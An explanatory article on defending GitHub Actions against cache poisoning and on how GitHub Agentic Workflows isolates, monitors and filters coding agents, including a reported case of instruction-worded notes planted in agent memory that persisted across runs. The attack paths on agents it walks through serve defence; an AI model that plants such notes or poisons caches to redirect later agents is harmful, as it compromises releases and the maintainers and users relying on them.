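In September 2026, GitHub added a setting called `cache-mode`, as Gooding (2026) reported in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*. In an earlier public proposal for the design, GitHub acknowledged that a trusted release could load content it had neither produced nor reviewed. GitHub had considered this problem minor when Khan raised it in 2024.

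An author can apply the setting to a whole workflow or to a single job, and the job's setting takes priority. It has three values:

- `write` lets the job load and save cache files.
- `read` lets it load files but not save them.
- `none` lets it do neither.

GitHub enforces the choice through the job's token, which contains the permitted mode. The cache service checks the token at each request, so code that takes over the job cannot give itself more access. This closes the gap that the TanStack attacker used.

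The default is `write`, so existing workflows keep working and gain no protection until someone edits them. The first version also has no control for administrators, so an organisation that wants `read` as its standard has to rely on each workflow's author to set it.

A commenter on the proposal objected to an example in which a release job loads the cache and also has `write` access. Nightly builds commonly save to the same cache, so a compromised nightly build could still poison the release. GitHub's rules would allow this because scheduled runs count as trusted, even though a nightly run may execute a compromised component that it downloaded that night.

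Only `none` protects a release job from other runs, because the danger comes from what the job loads. Changing the job from `write` to `read` would protect other runs from it, but the job could still load what they saved.

Another solution would be to separate caches by repository, workflow or branch, as an entry in GitHub's public roadmap proposes. A release workflow could then keep a cache that the nightly build cannot write to, although an earlier release run could still poison the cache for later ones.

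Other commenters asked GitHub to show which run created a cache entry whenever a job loads it. This would help more with investigating attacks than with preventing them, because GitHub's audit log does not show cache writes.

### The change to fetching outsiders' code

A related change in June made the first stage of an attack like TanStack's harder. GitHub's standard step for fetching code now blocks fetching a fork's pull request in `pull_request_target` workflows, and in some workflows that start after another one finishes. On 16 July GitHub extended this restriction to older major versions of the step, but projects that had fixed an exact version still had to upgrade. The restriction does not cover code that a workflow fetches by other means, and workflow authors can switch it off. Smith (2026) reported in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* that a default block on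 the `pull_request_target` event itself would start on 2 November.

Both this change and the June cache restriction took effect without most projects having to do anything, which is unusual for GitHub. Houwing (2026) recalls in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that GitHub's 2023 switch to a read-only repository token by default applied only to new organisations and repositories. Many of the newer protections are also optional for existing organisations.

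### What SLSA requires of a build cache

SLSA, the set of standards that Khan compared GitHub's cache with in 2024, has three levels for builds. The first requires a package to come with provenance. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign the provenance. The third requires the service to isolate builds from each other, so that one build cannot obtain the service's signing key, interfere with another build running at the same time, or leave something behind that changes a later one.

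For caches, this means one build must not be able to plant false entries that another build uses. A build must also produce the same output with or without the cache, but Khan's demonstration build did not.

The rule on false entries also applies to trusted builds. Since GitHub's June change, a stranger's run can no longer write to the default branch's cache, but a nightly build can still write entries that a release build loads. A release that uses the shared cache therefore still seems to fall short of the third level. The commenter who raised the nightly problem drew the same conclusion, recommended that publishing jobs not use caches, and wanted npm's command-line program to warn anyone publishing from a run that had loaded cached files.

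A package built from a poisoned cache can also have valid SLSA provenance, as in the TanStack attack. The provenance format has a field for the components a build used, but even at the third level, the build service only has to make a reasonable effort to list them all. The provenance can therefore omit a file that came from the cache and still meet the standard.

Another commenter proposed marking the provenance of any run that reads a cache as "poisoned". This would be an integrity label, as described earlier, that drops as soon as the run reads a shared store. It would have flagged TanStack's malicious packages. But it would also flag every harmless release that uses a cache, so people might soon ignore it unless most projects first stopped using caches for releases.

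### Releases without a cache

The simplest remedy is to build releases without a cache. The release job then downloads its dependencies from the original source each time and can check them against the hashes listed in the project's files. An author can leave out the caching steps or set `cache-mode` to `none`, which is safer because some tools turn on caching by default.

The drawback of isolation is the time it adds, and there is little published evidence about how much. Forge's *Exact-SHA Archives Cut Checkout 89%* gives figures for one project, where a cache made the build slower. Installing the project's components from scratch took 31 seconds, while installing them from a cache of about a gigabyte took 70 seconds, even though the job reused 548 packages and downloaded nothing. Saving the cache had taken another 57 seconds.

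Timings from one project are a poor guide to others, because a cache presumably saves far more time when a project has to compile large components than when it only downloads them. But only release jobs have to run without the cache. The checks on every proposed change can still use it, and most projects release much less often than they test.

A cache-free release job is not enough if other jobs have equally powerful credentials, as Cline's nightly job did. The rule has to cover every job that can publish and every job that builds what those jobs publish.

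Isolation also has to be combined with thoroughly replacing credentials after an attack. In December 2024, attackers poisoned the cache of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. Houwing recounts that the project's own release workflow loaded the poisoned cache and built two releases that secretly mined cryptocurrency. The attackers then uploaded two more themselves, using a publishing token that nobody had revoked. Building without a cache should have kept the miner out of the first two releases but would not have stopped the other two.

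npm added a further barrier in May 2026. Under *staged publishing*, described by GitHub, which owns npm, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second form of identification. A compromised run can prepare a release but cannot put it before users by itself. A maintainer would probably have been suspicious of 84 unexpected TanStack versions. A poisoned build of a release that the maintainer was expecting would look much more normal, and the maintainer might approve it.

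Projects have to turn on staged publishing themselves. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026), GitHub's automatic changes are moderate, while the strongest protections are optional and projects have adopted them unevenly.

### How GitHub isolates its agents

GitHub Agentic Workflows is an open-source system for running coding agents on GitHub Actions. It became generally available on 28 October 2026, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026). A maintainer describes a task in plain English, such as sorting new issues, and the system turns the description into a standard workflow.

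The design assumes that an attacker may take complete control of the agent. GitHub describes these stages:

1. Fixed code checks who triggered the run and cleans the text that the agent will read, for instance by removing links to unapproved sites and cutting very long messages.
2. The agent works in a container, a closed-off part of the server, with read-only access to the repository. Other containers control its network connections and pass its requests to the model.
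3. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, the system saves the request as an artifact and does not carry it out yet.
4. A second AI agent, with no write permissions, examines the artifact for leaked secrets and harmful code. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
5. Separate jobs carry out the remaining requests. Each has only the permission for its own kind of change, so the job that posts comments cannot edit code.

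The artifact in the third step is a shared store that an untrusted run writes to and privileged jobs read from. Unlike in the chained workflows OWASP warns about, these jobs accept only certain kinds of request. Fixed limits, such as a maximum number of pull requests, hold even if the attacker fools both agents. Within those limits, a compromised agent can still post a misleading comment or propose bad code.

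Much depends on the maintainer's configuration. The system's strict mode rejects workflows that give the agent write permissions, but GitHub states that its checks on requests do not make up for wrongly assigned permissions. It also suggests setting `cache-mode` to `none` for these workflows as an extra precaution.

### Filtering what the agent reads

GitHub's agentic workflows can limit what an agent sees on a project's page. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains how the system sorts issues, comments and code into five integrity levels.

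| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Accepted pull requests and code on the default branch |
| `approved` | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| `none` | Content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| `blocked` | Content from users the project has blocked |

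The maintainer chooses the lowest level an agent may read. GitHub Next suggests `merged` for agents that review code, `approved` for those that update documentation, and `unapproved` for those that sort issues. The filter uses the content's author and whether a maintainer has endorsed it, so an attacker can't get a message through by rewording it.

The method comes from a theory called decentralised information flow control. Every agent and every piece of data has two sets of tags, one for secrecy and one for integrity. An agent may read an item if

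secrecy(item) ⊆ secrecy(agent) and integrity(item) ⊇ minimum integrity(agent)

and may write to a place if

secrecy(place) ⊇ secrecy(agent) and integrity(place) ⊆ integrity(agent).

The symbol ⊆ means that every tag in the first set is also in the second, and ⊇ means the reverse. The integrity conditions are close to Biba's strict rules. The system hides any item below the minimum, so the agent's own level never has to drop as it would under a low-water-mark policy. However, the agent may miss something useful.

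One part of the system, called a guard, contains the GitHub-specific logic and assigns the tags. Another part compares the sets of tags without any information about what they mean. GitHub Next wants to add other services, such as Slack, by writing a new guard for each one and leaving the comparison unchanged. For now the filter covers content from GitHub, so an agent that also reads web pages could presumably still pick up a stranger's text there, whatever minimum its maintainer has chosen. The system also tracks secrecy tags but does not yet enforce them.

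Maintainers can make exceptions by listing trusted accounts, or by endorsing a single issue with a label or an emoji reaction. A disapproving reaction overrides these, and a block on the author overrides everything. Endorsement is the kind of check Clark and Wilson described, done by a person, so its reliability depends on how well that person reads the issue. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the system will treat the attacker's comments as `approved`.

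The filter's main drawback is that it can hide strangers' messages from an agent whose job is to sort them. GitHub's *Weekly Update* of 20 April 2026 describes a run in which the filter hid an issue from the company's triage agent before the agent could read the title. The agent left the issue unlabelled and asked the maintainers to look at it. This is safe, but it gives the work back to people. A project that wants an agent to handle every stranger's report has to choose the `none` level and rely on the other protections.

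### Memory caches separated by trust

Agents in this system can keep files between runs in a *cache memory*, which uses the same GitHub service as build caches. By default each workflow has its own, but an author can share one among all the workflows in a repository. Since version 0.64.3, released on 29 March 2026, the system has kept a separate branch of this memory for each integrity level. According to GitHub's *Cache Memory*, the separation applies when a workflow sets a minimum level for what its agent reads. That minimum also becomes the level of the run.

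| Level of the run | Memory it can see |
|---|---|
| `merged` | `merged` |
| `approved` | `approved` and `merged` |
| `unapproved` | `unapproved`, `approved` and `merged` |
| `none` | All levels |

Before a run, the system opens the branch for the run's level and adds the notes from all higher levels. If two notes conflict, it uses the one from the higher level. Afterwards it saves the agent's changes only to that branch. An agent that reads strangers' comments can therefore use notes from a code review agent, but the code review agent never sees what the first agent wrote.

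GitHub's announcement of 30 March contradicts the reference page. According to the announcement, an `unapproved` run can no longer read what a `merged` run has written. That would protect secrets but would not prevent poisoning. The reference page is more likely to be right, because its table is consistent with the procedure the page describes and with the stated aim of protecting more trusted runs from poisoning.

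GitHub also includes the filtering policy in the label of each saved memory. If a maintainer changes the policy, the next run starts with an empty memory. The upgrade in March discarded all older memories because the system had no record of how trustworthy their sources were. If the maintainer has turned on the AI threat check, the system saves new memory only after the check passes.

This automatically applies the split store recommended under the minimum rule, but it depends on the run's level being correct. If a `merged` agent also reads web pages, which the filter does not label, text from those pages could enter the most trusted memory.

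### The April report about planted notes

Separating levels does not protect runs at the same level from each other. In April 2026, szabta89 reported in *Cache-memory commit pipeline persists executable files and instruction-shaped content across runs* that a run using `none`-level memory in version 0.65.6 wrote an executable file and a note worded as an instruction. The system saved both without examining them, and the next run received them unchanged. They were still there after five runs.

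The report shows the note being written and loaded, but it does not show a later agent obeying it. The later run also gained no permissions, because it belonged to the same workflow. The risk is similar to that of the false memories in ChatGPT. It would be more serious if an author shared the memory across a repository, because the next workflow to load the note could have more powerful permissions.

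GitHub fixed part of the problem in version 0.68.6, released on 17 April. The release note does not mention the report, but the change closely matches one of the report's four requests.

| Request in the report | What GitHub's documents describe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make restored files non-executable | The system removes planted executables and forbidden file types before each run | Fixed (documented) |
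| Reject notes worded as instructions | The release note mentions no such check | Probably not fixed (inferred) |
| Give the agent structured records instead of files | The agent still sees ordinary files | Not adopted (documented) |
| Stop loading memories older than a set age | A scheduled job deletes all but the newest saved copy | Not fixed in the form requested (inferred) |

Restricting file types does little against planted text. According to GitHub's reference page, the system allows all types unless the author lists the permitted ones, and most agents need text files for their notes anyway. The AI threat check may catch some planted instructions, but in the experiments on memory, such checks were weakest against false statements that don't look like orders.

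The scheduled clean-up announced in GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 13 April has a similar limit. Each run starts from the previous run's memory and saves a new copy, so the newest copy can contain a note from months ago even though GitHub deletes unused cache entries after seven days. To remove a planted note, someone has to delete it or discard the whole memory.

### The controls applied to three known attacks

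The next table applies each control to the attacks on Cline and TanStack and to the path that Depi disclosed for Codex. A result is "documented" if GitHub describes it for that kind of run, and "inferred" if it follows from the documentation and what investigators know about the case. None of the results come from repeating the attacks.

| Control | Cline | TanStack | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| June cache change (automatic) | Stops the triage run from writing to the cache (inferred) | Stops the measuring run from writing to the cache (documented) | Stops the labelling run from writing to the cache (inferred) |
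| `cache-mode` set to `read` or `none` on the untrusted run | Stops the write (documented) | Stops the write (documented) | Stops the write (documented) |
| No cache in jobs that build or publish releases | Protects the nightly job (inferred) | Protects the release job (inferred) | Protects the build job (inferred) |
| June checkout change (mostly automatic) | No effect, because the attack began with an issue (documented) | Blocks the stranger's code if the workflow used GitHub's standard step (inferred) | No effect, because the path began with an issue (documented) |
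| Staged publishing on npm | Holds the release for approval (documented) | Holds the releases for approval (documented) | Holds the release for approval (documented) |
| Isolated agent with checked outputs | Probably keeps the agent away from the build cache (inferred) | No effect, because no agent was involved (inferred) | Probably keeps the agent away from the build cache (inferred) |
| Filtering by author | Hides the issue if its author is below the chosen level (inferred) | No effect (inferred) | Hides the issue if its author is below the chosen level (inferred) |
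| Separated memory caches | No effect, because the attack did not use agent memory (inferred) | No effect (inferred) | No effect (inferred) |

The June cache change is the only automatic control that interrupts all three paths. It does not help if a project needs a scheduled agent to read public issues, and the project then depends on controls its maintainers have to choose. Staged publishing would not have protected Cline's editor extensions, because they are not npm packages.

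### Stores these controls leave open

GitHub's agent system has two other kinds of memory, according to GitHub's *memory ops*. *Repository memory* keeps files indefinitely in a branch of the repository, and *comment memory* keeps notes in comments on an issue or pull request. GitHub documents the separation by trust level for cache memory. For repository memory, *Repo Memory* recommends limits on the type, size and number of files, protection for the branch, and possibly a separate repository. These measures restrict what an agent can save, but a short planted note could satisfy all of them. Version control lets maintainers see when the note appeared and restore an earlier version.

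The cache rules don't cover artifacts that ordinary workflows pass to each other, so each receiving workflow still has to check them. Workspaces are also mostly uncovered. An author can tell GitHub's agents to skip the project's general instruction file, which suits tasks such as sorting issues, but agents that write code usually need it. None of these controls cover files left on a project's own server, settings in a developer's home folder, or the memories of assistants such as ChatGPT.
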